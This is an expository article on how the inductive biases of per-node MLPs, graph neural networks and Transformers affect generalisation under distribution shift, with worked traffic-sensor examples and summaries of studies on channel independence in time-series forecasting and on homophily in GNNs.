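# How the inductive biases of MLPs, graph neural networks and Transformers shape their generalisation under distribution shift

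## What inductive bias and distribution shift are

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples that pair an input with the right output. Generalisation is how well the trained network does on inputs outside those examples. Three designs, or architectures, are common when the data consist of many related items, such as the sensors of a road network or the atoms of a molecule. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of fully connected layers, applied here to each item, or node, separately. A graph neural network (GNN) combines the state of each node with the states of its neighbours in a graph. A Transformer, the design behind current language models, lets each node use information from every other node. Each design is based on a different assumption about how the nodes affect one another, and these assumptions matter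 most when conditions differ from those of training.

### Many functions fit the same data

Training examples alone do not determine a function. For example, a straight line and infinitely many curves pass through any two points, but they disagree almost everywhere else. Jegelka (2022) explains in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* that predictions for inputs unlike any in the training data therefore depend on the architecture, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the training algorithm.

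The disagreement can be arbitrarily large. Jegelka's survey includes a theorem about two collections of graphs, where every graph in the second has at least one node whose surroundings occur nowhere in the first. If some GNN can solve a task of predicting a number for a whole graph, then another GNN, at most three layers deeper, solves the task perfectly on the first collection but has an arbitrarily large error on every graph in the second. The theorem proves that such a network exists, not that training would find it. Trained networks behave more regularly than this worst case. For instance, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a common kind of MLP becomes nearly linear outside its training range. Still, a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that a GNN will be accurate on graphs containing nodes with unfamiliar surroundings.

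An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal definition from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in which the inductive bias is the smallest set of assumptions from which the prediction can be deduced, given the training data and a new input. For example, two points on a function determine its value at a new input only if we also assume something about the function, such as that it is a straight line.

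According to *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), the no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learning method needs an inductive bias, or preference among functions, to generalise. Any such preference helps on some data distributions and hurts on others. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) explain that a bias that suits the problem reduces the number of examples a model needs, while a mismatched one lowers performance by constraining the model too strongly.

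### Architecture and gradient descent

A network's inductive bias comes partly from its architecture and partly from its training procedure. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Implicit bias is the tendency of this procedure to reach some settings of the weights rather than others that fit the data equally well.

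When several sets of weights fit the training data equally well, the training method can determine which one a model learns. Suppose a model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its only training example has input (1, 2) and output 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit this example perfectly, but for a new input (1, 0) they predict 5, 3 and 1. With squared error as the loss, every gradient descent step is a multiple of the training input (1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) can therefore move only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and they stop at (1, 2), the fitting solution closest to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that, for linear least squares, gradient descent from zero with infinitely small steps leads to the fitting solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, that is, the shortest vector of weights.

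The architecture can change this preference without changing which functions the network can represent. A linear diagonal network replaces each weight with a product of several trainable numbers. It still computes only linear functions, but training from small initial values now tends towards sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. In the example above, the sparse choice with the smallest total weight is (0, 2.5), which predicts 0 for the new input. Earlier work established this tendency for infinitely small training steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the analysis to steps of realistic size and finds that the step size also influences the solution.

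There is much less theory for nonlinear networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models of one or two neurons with the ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. On random data with far more dimensions than examples, gradient descent ends near the minimum-norm solution but not exactly at it. No such rule holds in general for unfavourable data, and an earlier counterexample used only three data points.

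Experiments on untrained networks can isolate the architecture's contribution to inductive bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) set the weights of such networks at random and examined the resulting functions. Even simple MLPs produced functions of some levels of complexity far more often than others. The favoured level depended on components such as ReLU, and Transformers inherited the preference from their components. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work on untrained networks which shows that the architecture alone can explain neural networks' preference for simple functions, which many researchers had attributed to gradient descent.

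The training procedure also contributes measurably to inductive bias. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four architectures, including an MLP and a Transformer, to forecast the volatility of US stocks. They held the starting weights and the order of the data fixed and changed only the optimiser, the variant of gradient descent used. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the predictions from two optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs with either one. The exception was a Transformer under two of the optimisers. Predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. Models can therefore have nearly the same test score even when training has selected different functions. Any comparison of architectures is also made under a particular training procedure,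 which can affect the functions they learn.

### One formula for three architectures

The three architectures differ in where a node's information comes from, and one formula covers all of them. Write *h*ᵢ for the current state of node *i*, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's input. One layer computes the new state as

$$h_i' = \varphi\Big(h_i,\ \sum_j a_{ij}\,\psi(h_j)\Big)$$

Here ψ transforms the state of each node *j*, the weight *a*ᵢⱼ sets how much of it reaches node *i*, and φ combines the weighted sum with the node's own state. All nodes share the same φ and ψ, which training determines. Veličković (2023), in *Everything is Connected*, derives the three architectures as cases of this scheme:

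- In a per-node MLP the weights on all other nodes are zero. The new state depends on the node's own state and on nothing else.
- In a GNN the graph sets the weights. They are zero for every node that is not a neighbour, and a common choice for the neighbours is an equal share each. Collecting and combining the neighbours' states in this way is message passing.
- In a Transformer the model computes the weights from the data. It gives each pair of nodes a similarity score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. These shares are the attention weights, and one of them goes to the node itself, as Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, makes explicit.

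GNNs and Transformers overlap. A graph attention network takes each node's neighbours from the graph but computes their weights from the data. Mijangos and colleagues prove that ordinary self-attention assumes a graph with an edge between every pair of nodes, because a softmax over finite scores never gives a weight of exactly zero. Setting a score to minus infinity removes the edge, and a Transformer that does this for every pair not connected in the input graph is restricted to that graph's edges, as a GNN is. Message passing in general is also somewhat broader than the formula, since each message may depend on the receiving node as well as the sending one.

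An example with four road sensors illustrates the difference. Sensors A, B, C and D stand in that order along one road, and each sensor's neighbours are the ones directly next to it. The state of each sensor is the length of the queue there in tens of cars, which is 1 at A, 0 at B and C, and 2 at D. To keep the arithmetic simple, let ψ leave the states unchanged, let φ add the weighted sum to the sensor's own state, and let the similarity score of two sensors be the product of their states.

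| Sensor | Queue | New state, per-node MLP | New state, GNN | New state, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.45 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.82 |

For sensor C, the GNN averages the queues at B and D, which gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1. For sensor A, the Transformer's scores with A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 0 and 2. The softmax raises *e* to each score and divides by the total to get weights of 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.61. The weighted sum of the queues is 1.45, and adding A's own state gives 2.45. More than half of the weight falls on D, the sensor furthest from A, because its queue is long.

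When the queue at D clears, only D's state changes in the MLP. In the GNN, C's state also changes, but A's stays at 1 because information from D needs three layers of message passing to reach A. In the Transformer, A's state drops from 2.45 to 1.48 in one layer. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether traffic at D is related to traffic at A.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Inherently Good Generalizers*, used the similarity between MLPs and graph neural networks (GNNs) to separate the effect of architecture from that of training. They trained a per-node MLP to sort scientific papers by subject, then added message passing along the citations between papers at test time, without changing any weights. On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers, this raised accuracy from 55.30% to 75.86%, compared with 74.82% for a GNN that had used message passing throughout training.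 The benefit of the graph on Cora therefore came almost entirely from the architecture rather than from training the weights with message passing. This was less true on a much larger citation network, where adding message passing at test time raised the accuracy of one version of the model from 53.86% to 62.65%, while the GNN of the same design reached 68.56%.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

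Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and target stays the same. Niv and Rabin (2025), in *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, define it for graphs as a difference between training and test in the distribution of the input *G*, with the probability of each label *Y* given *G* unchanged. A traffic model trained on ordinary weekdays and used on a holiday weekend faces covariate shift if a given pattern of queues still leads to the same delays. If the holiday queues are only more frequent, the training data still contain comparable situations, but if they are longer than any in the training data, the forecast depends on the inductive bias alone.

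Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. For example, a city might retime its traffic lights so that a queue that used to take ten minutes to clear now takes five. The readings look the same as before, but the correct forecast is different. No architecture can infer the new relation from inputs identical to the old ones, so the model needs new data or an input that reveals the change.

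The graph can also change, in its links or its size. Jegelka lists graphs of different sizes and graphs whose nodes have different numbers of neighbours among the shifts a GNN may face. In traffic, for example, a road may close, or a model trained on a town with fifty sensors may be used in a city with a thousand. Suppose the road between B and C closes while all four queues are at their original lengths. B now has only A as a neighbour and C has only D, so the GNN's new states rise from 0.5 to 1 at B and from 1 to 2 at C. The MLP's and Transformer's outputs stay the same because neither model takes the road map as an input.

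The kind of shift a closure causes depends on the model's inputs. A GNN takes the graph as input, so a closure can count as covariate shift, and Niv and Rabin classify a change in graph size the same way. For the per-node MLP, the same closure may be concept shift, because B's own readings are unchanged but the correct prediction from them is different. Real cases mix the kinds of shift. For example, a city's traffic levels, roads and people's habits may all have changed a year after a forecasting model was trained.

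### Error and gap

The generalisation gap under shift is the difference between a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. For accuracy, the gap is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score. For an error measure such as the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of a forecast's error, the order is reversed so that a positive gap always means the model performs worse out of distribution.

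A model can have a small gap and still forecast poorly. A model that forecasts 50 km/h for every road at every hour might have an MAE of 12 km/h both in training conditions and after a shift, which is a gap of zero. A second model with an MAE of 3 km/h before the shift and 6 km/h after it has a gap of 3 km/h, yet its error after the shift is half that of the first model. The out-of-distribution error alone is also incomplete, because it doesn't show how much the shift increased the error. A third model with an MAE of 6 km/h both before and after would tie with the second after the shift, but the shift didn't increase its error, so protection against shift would be the wrong remedy. Even the two figures together need some care, because the new conditions may be easier or harder to forecast.

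Such reversals occur in real experiments. One of Niv and Rabin's tests uses handwritten digits represented as graphs, with colours at test time that did not occur in training. Under ordinary training, a model built on attention alone fell from 46.38% accuracy to 23.43%, a gap of about 23 points. A GNN with one extra node that exchanges messages with all the others fell from 78.84% to 28.74%, a gap of about 50 points. The attention model is much more robust when measured by the gap, but it is less accurate on the new colours, and its gap is smaller in large part because it had less accuracy to lose.

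## The independence assumption of MLPs

A per-node MLP uses only a node's own data, so events at other nodes cannot disturb its predictions. This helps under some distribution shifts, but it also means the model cannot use information from other nodes to improve its predictions. Researchers can test this trade-off directly in time series forecasting by training the same architecture with and without access to the other series.

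### Features and nodes

A fully connected layer combines every number it receives, so an MLP does not treat all its inputs as independent. Suppose a road sensor reports the number of cars per minute and their average speed. Five cars a minute at 90 km/h means a nearly empty road, but five cars a minute at 10 km/h means a jam. An MLP can learn to tell these apart because it combines the count with the speed.

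Node independence comes from applying the MLP to one sensor at a time. The forecast for B then uses B's two numbers, and nothing that happens at A can change it. A modeller could instead feed all four numbers into one larger MLP with an output for each sensor. That network is an MLP too, but its forecast for B can depend on A. With a single linear layer, and with *x* for a sensor's inputs and *ŷ* for its forecast, the larger model is

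$$\begin{pmatrix}\hat y_A\\ \hat y_B\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}W_{AA}&W_{AB}\\ W_{BA}&W_{BB}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_A\\ x_B\end{pmatrix}$$

In the per-node model, *W*_AB and *W*_BA are zero, and *W*_AA equals *W*_BB because the sensors share their weights.

The assumption is that A's record adds nothing useful to the forecast for B once the model has B's own record. A and B can still be statistically related. For example, both may have a rush hour at eight, and their forecasts will then rise together.

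Model names can be misleading here. The traffic model in *M3-Net* (Jin, Lai and colleagues, 2025) consists of MLPs but is not node-independent, because its "Spatial MLP" pools the sensors into ten groups, transforms the groups' states and passes the results back to each sensor. Its "Channel MLP" combines the features of a single sensor, although in most forecasting papers a channel is a whole series.

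### Channel independence

Forecasting researchers call node independence channel independence. A model receives the last *L* values of each of *C* series and predicts the next *H* values of each. By the definition of Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, the model is channel-independent if a single function *f* produces every forecast from that series' own past:

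$$\hat{Y}_c = f(x_c)\quad\text{for every series } c$$

A channel-dependent, or mixing, model may use the past of all *C* series for each forecast.

*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) points out that when all series share *f*, the number of weights does not grow with the number of series, and every series provides extra training data for the same weights. A linear model that predicts 96 steps from the last 96 needs 9,216 weights if it treats each series independently. An unrestricted mixing version for 862 road sensors needs 862² times as many, or about 6.8 billion.

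Papers use the term "channel independence" differently, however. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) applies it to a separate linear model for each series, which removes weight sharing as well as the links between series. Independence also doesn't require an MLP, since PatchTST is a Transformer that, in its original form, applies attention only to segments of one series' past. Comparing independent models with mixing models is therefore not the same as comparing MLPs with Transformers.

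### The linear forecasters

In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple model that forecasts each series independently, multiplying its past values by a weight matrix shared by all series. They compared it with five Transformers on nine datasets covering traffic, electricity, weather, exchange rates and influenza-like illness. Its mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared forecast errors, was in most cases 20–50% lower than that of FEDformer, the strongest of the Transformers.

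A variant called NLinear subtracts the latest value of each series from the input and adds it back to the forecast. If a series moves to a new level but keeps the same pattern around it, NLinear's forecast shifts by the same amount. On exchange rates, even repeating the latest value beat all the Transformers by around 45%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Transformers had overfitted to sudden changes in the training data.

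The comparison did not isolate the effect of architecture. The linear models received 336 past time steps and the Transformers only 96, because longer inputs did not reduce the Transformers' errors. The linear models also forecast each series from its own past alone, while the Transformers combined information across series.

### The same models with and without mixing

Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*, separated the effect of independence from that of architecture by training seven kinds of model in both an independent and a mixing version. The models were a linear model, boosted decision trees, a two-layer MLP, a recurrent network, a convolutional network and two Transformers. They used the nine datasets of Zeng and colleagues. All models received 96 past steps and predicted 48 or 96 steps ahead, except on the short illness dataset, where they received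 36 and predicted 24 or 36.

Some mixing models were too large for the hardware, which left 120 comparisons. Independence reduced the MAE by more than 10% in 92 of them and raised it by more than 10% in four, all on the illness data. The average reduction ranged from about 20% for the linear model to 34% for the MLP. The table gives the MAE at the shorter horizon for three of the models on five of the datasets, with the mixing version first. All series are standardised.

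| Dataset | Linear | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 321 customers | 0.488 / 0.275 | 0.385 / 0.287 | 0.352 / 0.281 |
| ETTh2, 7 transformer readings | 0.645 / 0.302 | 1.028 / 0.319 | 0.829 / 0.347 |
| Traffic, 862 road sensors | too large / 0.428 | 26.834 / 0.406 | 0.364 / 0.303 |
| Weather, 21 measurements | 0.219 / 0.229 | 0.218 / 0.230 | 0.343 / 0.232 |
| Illness, 7 series | 0.955 / 1.163 | 1.161 / 1.358 | 1.508 / 1.348 |

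The mixing MLP failed completely on Traffic, which inflates the MLP's average improvement from 26% to 34%. On Weather and the illness data, mixing helped the linear model and the MLP but hurt the Transformer, so whether mixing helps depends on the architecture as well as the data.

These results also help explain the success of the linear forecasters. On Traffic at a horizon of 96 steps, the independent linear model had an MSE of 0.651, almost the same as the mixing Transformer's 0.650, while the independent Transformer had 0.526. The linear model of Zeng and colleagues reached 0.410 at the same horizon, but it used a longer input of 336 past steps. Its lead over Transformers on this dataset therefore owed much to the longer input and to independence.

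### Capacity and robustness

Han and colleagues use the linear model to explain why ignoring information can help. Their argument relies on autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own values a given number of steps earlier. Assume that every series has mean zero, the same variance and stable statistics. The least-squares weights *W* of the independent model then satisfy

$$\sum_c R'_c=\Big(\sum_c R_c\Big)W$$

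Here *R*_c contains the autocorrelations of series *c* within the input window, and *R*′_c contains those between the input window and the values to predict. Only the sums over all series matter, so opposite changes in two series can cancel out. The mixing model's weights instead depend on each series' autocorrelations separately and on the correlations between every pair of series.

For example, suppose a model predicts the next value at two sensors from their latest values. The sensors are uncorrelated with each other, and each has variance one. In the training data, the correlation between one value and the next is 0.9 at A and 0.5 at B. The mixing model learns a weight of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, while the independent model learns the average, 0.7, for both. A weight *w* at a sensor with correlation *ρ* gives an expected squared error of 1 − 2*wρ* + *w*², which leads to these averages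 over the two sensors:

| Conditions | Mixing model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 0.9 at A, 0.5 at B | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| The two correlations swap | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Both correlations become 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The mixing model is better than the independent model in-distribution but worse after the swap. The independent model's error does not change, because the average correlation is still 0.7. When the correlation falls only at A, the average falls too, and most of this protection disappears. Averaging helps much more against changes that offset one another across series than against changes in the same direction.

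Real series often change in ways that partly cancel. Han and colleagues compared autocorrelations between the training and test periods of nine datasets. On seven of them, the average over all series changed less than most individual series did. On Electricity, the change in the average was 500 times smaller than the change in the series that drifted most. The formula for the weights is proved under its assumptions, but the smaller drift of the average was measured only on these datasets and may not hold on others.

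They then split a model's error on new data into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\underbrace{(\text{error}-\text{lowest possible error})}_{\text{lack of robustness}}+\underbrace{\text{lowest possible error}}_{\text{lack of capacity}}$$

The lowest possible error is what the best model of the same kind would achieve on the new data. For linear models, mixing can never raise it, because a mixing model becomes an independent one when the weights between series are zero and the remaining blocks are equal. Robustness has to be measured, so Han and colleagues compared forecasts made with the best weights for the training period to forecasts made with the best weights for the test period. The difference was usually more than ten times larger for mixing models. In this analysis, mixing lost more in robustness than it gained in capacity on every dataset except Weather.

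The measurement does not separate distribution shift from ordinary overfitting, though, and treats both as a lack of robustness. A mixing linear model for Traffic has 82,752 weights for each value it predicts but only about 12,000 hours of training data, so it can fit those hours perfectly and still have poor weights, even if conditions never change.

The experiment also changes two things at once, because the mixing linear model has separate weights for each series and takes the other series as input. In the two-sensor example, the weights between A and B are zero in both models, so the independent model's advantage after the swap comes entirely from sharing weights across series. Sharing is not always better, though. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* describes earlier work in which separate linear models generalised better on some datasets, usually those with many series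 or complex patterns.

### Predicting residuals with regularisation

To keep the information in the other series but make mixing models less fragile, Han and colleagues propose Predict Residuals with Regularization (PRReg). As in NLinear, the model subtracts the latest value of each series from the input and adds it back to the output. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(X_i-N_i)+N_i,\;Y_i\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(f)$$

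In this formula, *X*ᵢ is the past of all the series in example *i*, *N*ᵢ their latest values, *Y*ᵢ their true future and ℓ the squared error. The penalty Ω grows with the size of the weights, and *λ* sets its strength. The larger *λ* is, the closer the forecast stays to the latest value and the less freedom the model has to use the other series.

With the best *λ* for each case, PRReg had a lower MSE than both plain mixing and independence in 12 of 15 comparisons. On ETTh1, another set of electrical transformer readings, the Transformer's MSE was 0.861 with mixing, 0.655 with independence and 0.539 with PRReg. On Electricity, independence still had a lower MSE than PRReg, at 0.185 against 0.218.

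These figures are biased towards PRReg because they use the best *λ* from the table of results, and the best *λ* varies widely between datasets. The independent models also lacked the subtraction and penalty, so the gains may not come from the other series at all. On exchange rates, the strongest penalties worked best. They push the model towards repeating the latest value, a forecast that was already hard to beat on that dataset.

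In a more recent compromise, Choi, Park and Cho (2026, *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*) trained a model to forecast each series independently, froze its weights, and let the other series add a correction of limited size. This improved the forecast in 12 of 16 combinations of dataset and horizon. Limiting the correction is sensible because which series are most closely related to a target depends on the forecast horizon. On one set of road sensors, the most closely related series were almost entirely different at 1 and 48 steps ahead.

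### Recent comparisons

Independence still performs better on most of the standard datasets, but by a smaller margin. Abdelmalak and colleagues tested four architectures with independence and with mixing, tuning the input length and other settings separately for each model. Independence did better in 21 of 28 comparisons, although three of the 28 results, all on Traffic, were decided because one version ran out of memory. For PatchTST on Electricity, the MSE was 0.159 with independence and 0.170 with mixing, a difference of about 6%. Han and colleagues had found differences of 26% and 37% with a Transformer on the same dataset. The architectures differ, but poor tuning of the mixing models may explain part of the earlier gap.

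On six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, the result reversed, and mixing won 18 comparisons to 6. Abdelmalak and colleagues explain this with Granger tests, which check whether a linear forecast of one series from its own past improves when the past of another series is added. With 96 past steps, the average test statistic was 88.5 for the chaotic systems and 1.4 for the standard datasets, so mixing had stronger links between series to use in the chaotic systems. The equations of the simulated systems also stay fixed, so a relation learned in training still holds in the test.

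*Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (2026) compares two versions of one model on air-quality data. The independent version had the lower error in 12 of 16 tests. On solar power data with 137 series, one mixing version's error roughly tripled at horizons beyond 96 steps.

Results differ for large pretrained models. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) presents a Transformer that forecasts datasets it has not trained on and lets users switch attention between series on or off. Switching it on raised the average improvement over a simple seasonal forecast by 4.1 percentage points across 100 tasks. When the model predicted the flow of German rivers, adding weather data raised its median score from 0.15 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. In another example, a shop had no sales during a long closure. The sales record alone did not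 show why, but with an input for whether the shop was open, the model anticipated the return of sales.

These gains include the effect of external inputs such as rainfall and opening days, which can be more informative than parallel sensors. *Pooling Helps, Learned Weighting Hurts In-Context* (Fore, Inder et al., 2026) tested groups of related series in the same model. Using the other series in a group reduced the MAE by 14–15% for Atlantic tide gauges, but changed it by less than half a percent on Traffic and Electricity. The benefit of mixing series therefore varies greatly between datasets, even with the same model and weights.

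None of these comparisons shows which kind of shift favours independence. The standard benchmarks train on earlier data and test on later data, so the shift is whatever changed in between. Independent models can also benefit from other protection against shift. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) introduces a method that adjusts forecasts during use. Compared with an earlier method of this type, it reduced the MSE by 10.87% for independent models and 10.18% for mixing ones.

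### A jam visible only upstream

*Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) lists connected roads among the cases where links between series can improve on forecasts made from a series' own past. Suppose cars take ten minutes to drive from sensor A to sensor B. On one evening in ten, a crowd leaves a stadium near A, and ten minutes later 60 cars a minute arrive at B and cause a jam. On other evenings, 20 cars a minute arrive. B's record looks the same on both kinds of evening until the crowd reaches it.

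An independent model must give the same forecast for B in both cases, because its input is the same. The forecast that minimises squared error is the average, 24 cars a minute. It is 4 too high on ordinary evenings and 36 too low on stadium evenings, which gives an MAE of 7.2. More training data or a larger network cannot reduce this error. A model that also receives A's record could predict both cases correctly.

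Average scores can hide such failures, because most hours contain no unusual event. When Jin and colleagues removed the part of M3-Net that mixes information between sensors, the MAE rose only from 18.30 to 18.42 on one set of California highway sensors and from 13.89 to 14.10 on another. The reduced model still had a learned vector for each sensor, like STID, a per-sensor MLP. These small differences are averages over whole test periods, so they do not show how either version performs during a jam that spreads from one sensor to the next.

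Whether independence helps under shift depends on what changes. If a new bypass takes the stadium traffic away from B, the mixing model will predict jams that don't happen, while the independent model's forecast of 24 will be only 4 too high every evening. If the stadium starts holding events every second evening, the relation between A and B is unchanged and the mixing model remains accurate, but the independent model still predicts 24 and its MAE rises from 7.2 to 20. The more frequent events are a covariate shift for the mixing model and a concept shift for the independent one because, as with a road closure, the kind of shift depends on the model's inputs.

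## The locality assumption of graph neural networks

A GNN with an edge between sensors A and B can use congestion at A to forecast a jam at B. To do this, it makes three assumptions about how nodes affect one another.

The graph determines which nodes interact. Battaglia and colleagues explain that an edge represents the assumption that two nodes may affect each other, and a missing edge the assumption that neither directly affects the other. These assumptions come from whoever constructs the graph, not from the architecture.

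A GNN applies the same functions φ and ψ at every node. Once trained, it can therefore run on a graph of any size, although it may not predict well on a much larger one. Ten extra cars at a neighbouring sensor also have the same effect on the prediction for a motorway as for a side street, unless the inputs distinguish the two.

The order of the neighbours makes no difference, because a sum, mean or maximum is the same in any order, and this reduces what a model has to learn. An MLP that reads five planets from one list might, in the worst case, have to learn each of the 120 possible orders separately. But ignoring order can discard useful information. In the earlier example with four sensors, C averages the queues at B and D and gets 1, whichever has the long queue. If traffic flows from A towards D, a queue at D can back up into C, while a queue at B will release cars towards C. The traffic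 model DCRNN deals with this through random walks in both directions along the graph, according to *DST-GTN* (2024).

### Receptive field

A node's receptive field is the set of nodes whose inputs can affect its output. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) proves that after *L* layers of local computation, this set contains only nodes within *L* edges of the node. More training data cannot extend this range. Some forecasting models pass messages after reading each time step. With twelve input steps, the oldest reading can travel twelve edges, but the latest can travel only one.

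Along a single road, each layer adds at most two sensors to the receptive field. In other graphs, the receptive field can grow exponentially with the number of layers, as *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) notes. If every node leads to three new ones, six layers bring in 1,092 other nodes, and the GNN has to compress their information into one state of fixed size. The resulting loss of information is called over-squashing. *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2025) gives evidence that a node's influence fades with distance, so the effective receptive field is smaller than the theoretical one. Researchers disagree about how much over-squashing matters. *Position* (2026) describes an experiment in which connecting all nodes directly improved an eight-layer GNN on real data, but questions the importance of over-squashing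 in practice.

### Homophily and the node's own state

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. For nodes that belong to classes, such as papers sorted by subject, Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, measure it as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class:

$$h=\frac{|\{(u,v)\in E:\ y_u=y_v\}|}{|E|}$$

Here *E* is the set of edges and *y* is a node's class. They generated citation networks with different values of *h* and trained several models on each. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages a node's state with those of its neighbours, while GraphSAGE keeps the node's own state separate from the neighbours' average. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

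| Model | *h* = 0.7 | *h* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.52 | 37.14 |
| GraphSAGE | 85.06 | 72.89 |
| MLP | 71.72 | 74.85 |

Giving a node's own state a separate weight can keep classes distinguishable when neighbours belong to different classes. Suppose one class has state 0, the other has state 1, and each node has a single neighbour from the other class. Averaging a node with its neighbour gives 0.5 everywhere, which makes the classes indistinguishable. With a weight of 1 for the node's own state and −1 for its neighbour's, the results are −1 and 1. Zhu and colleagues prove for a simplified one-layer GNN that, when homophily is low enough, mixing the two states allows smaller differences between training and test data to cause an error. With two classes and five neighbours per node, this result applies when *h* is below 0.45.

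However, low homophily alone does not make a GNN fail. If the GNN in the example averages only the neighbours, the two classes swap values and remain perfectly separate. Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result for one layer in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*. If all nodes of a class draw their neighbours from the same mix of classes, they have the same expected state, and their actual states tend to be closer to it when they have more neighbours. The classes remain distinguishable as long as their mixes differ enough. On Chameleon, a benchmark graph with *h* = 0.23, a well-tuned GCN reached 67.96% accuracy and an MLP 48.11%.

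A GNN therefore relies on a consistent pattern of neighbours, and a distribution shift can break that pattern. Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, analyse a one-layer linear GNN with two classes. In training, every node has *d* neighbours, and a share *h* of them belong to its own class. For a test node whose share is *h* + *α*, the score of the correct class exceeds that of the wrong one by 1 + 2*bα*, where

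$$b_{\text{mixed}}=\frac{d}{1+d(2h-1)},\qquad b_{\text{separate}}=\frac{d^2(2h-1)}{1+d^2(2h-1)^2}$$

The prediction is wrong when 1 + 2*bα* is negative. For *d* = 5, the formulas give these limits:

| Training homophily | Mixed model is wrong when the node's share is | Separate model is wrong when it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | above 0.40 | above 0.53 |
| 0.8 | below 0.40 | below 0.47 |

Loveland and colleagues conclude that separate weights generally make predictions less sensitive to such shifts. Their formulas support this when homophily is low, but at *h* = 0.8 the model with separate weights fails slightly earlier. Separate weights can also be redundant. They lowered performance on eight of ten graphs in *Neighbourhood Transformer* (2026), whose attention model already treats a node and its neighbours differently.

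GNNs also do poorly on nodes unlike their neighbours in real citation networks. *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) scored seven models from 0 to 1, counting every class equally, on the whole test set and on the nodes that shared a class with fewer than a quarter of their neighbours. On the PubMed network, the MLP scored 0.21 lower on these nodes than on the whole test set, and the GCN scored 0.36 lower. On the larger ogbn-arxiv network, the differences were 0.10 and 0.33. The MLP scored highest of the seven models on these nodes in both networks.

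But the averaging had not always destroyed the information. Ness and colleagues froze the part of the PubMed GCN that used the graph and retrained only the classifier on top, with more emphasis on the groups of nodes it handled worst. This recovered 89% of the improvement from retraining the whole model. Their GCN also carried each node's own state past the averaging step, which may explain why so much was recoverable. They found no clear evidence that nodes resembling their neighbours are hard to classify in a graph with low homophily, which is the reverse problem that Loveland and colleagues predict.

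### Given and learned graphs

In a citation network the edges are part of the data, but in forecasting someone has to choose them. Some traffic models, such as STGCN and DCRNN, use a graph given in advance, for instance one based on road distances. Others, such as Graph WaveNet and MTGNN, can learn edge weights during training. A learned graph may include useful links missing from the road map, but according to *DynaSTy* (2026), these models still assume that one graph fits all samples. When a road closes, an engineer can delete its edge from a given graph, but it is much less clear which learned weights to change.

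Maru, Han and Mamidala (2026), in *How Much Graph Is Too Much?*, tested how much the choice of edges matters. They started with a GRU (a recurrent network) that forecasts each node from its own past, then added message passing in several ways. The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the total observed value. Every graph version in the table passes messages once, after the GRU has read the whole input.

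| Model | Traffic speed, Los Angeles | Electricity demand, US |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 7.74 | 6.18 |
| Given graph, no gate | 7.96 | 9.21 |
| Given graph, gate | 7.64 | 5.27 |
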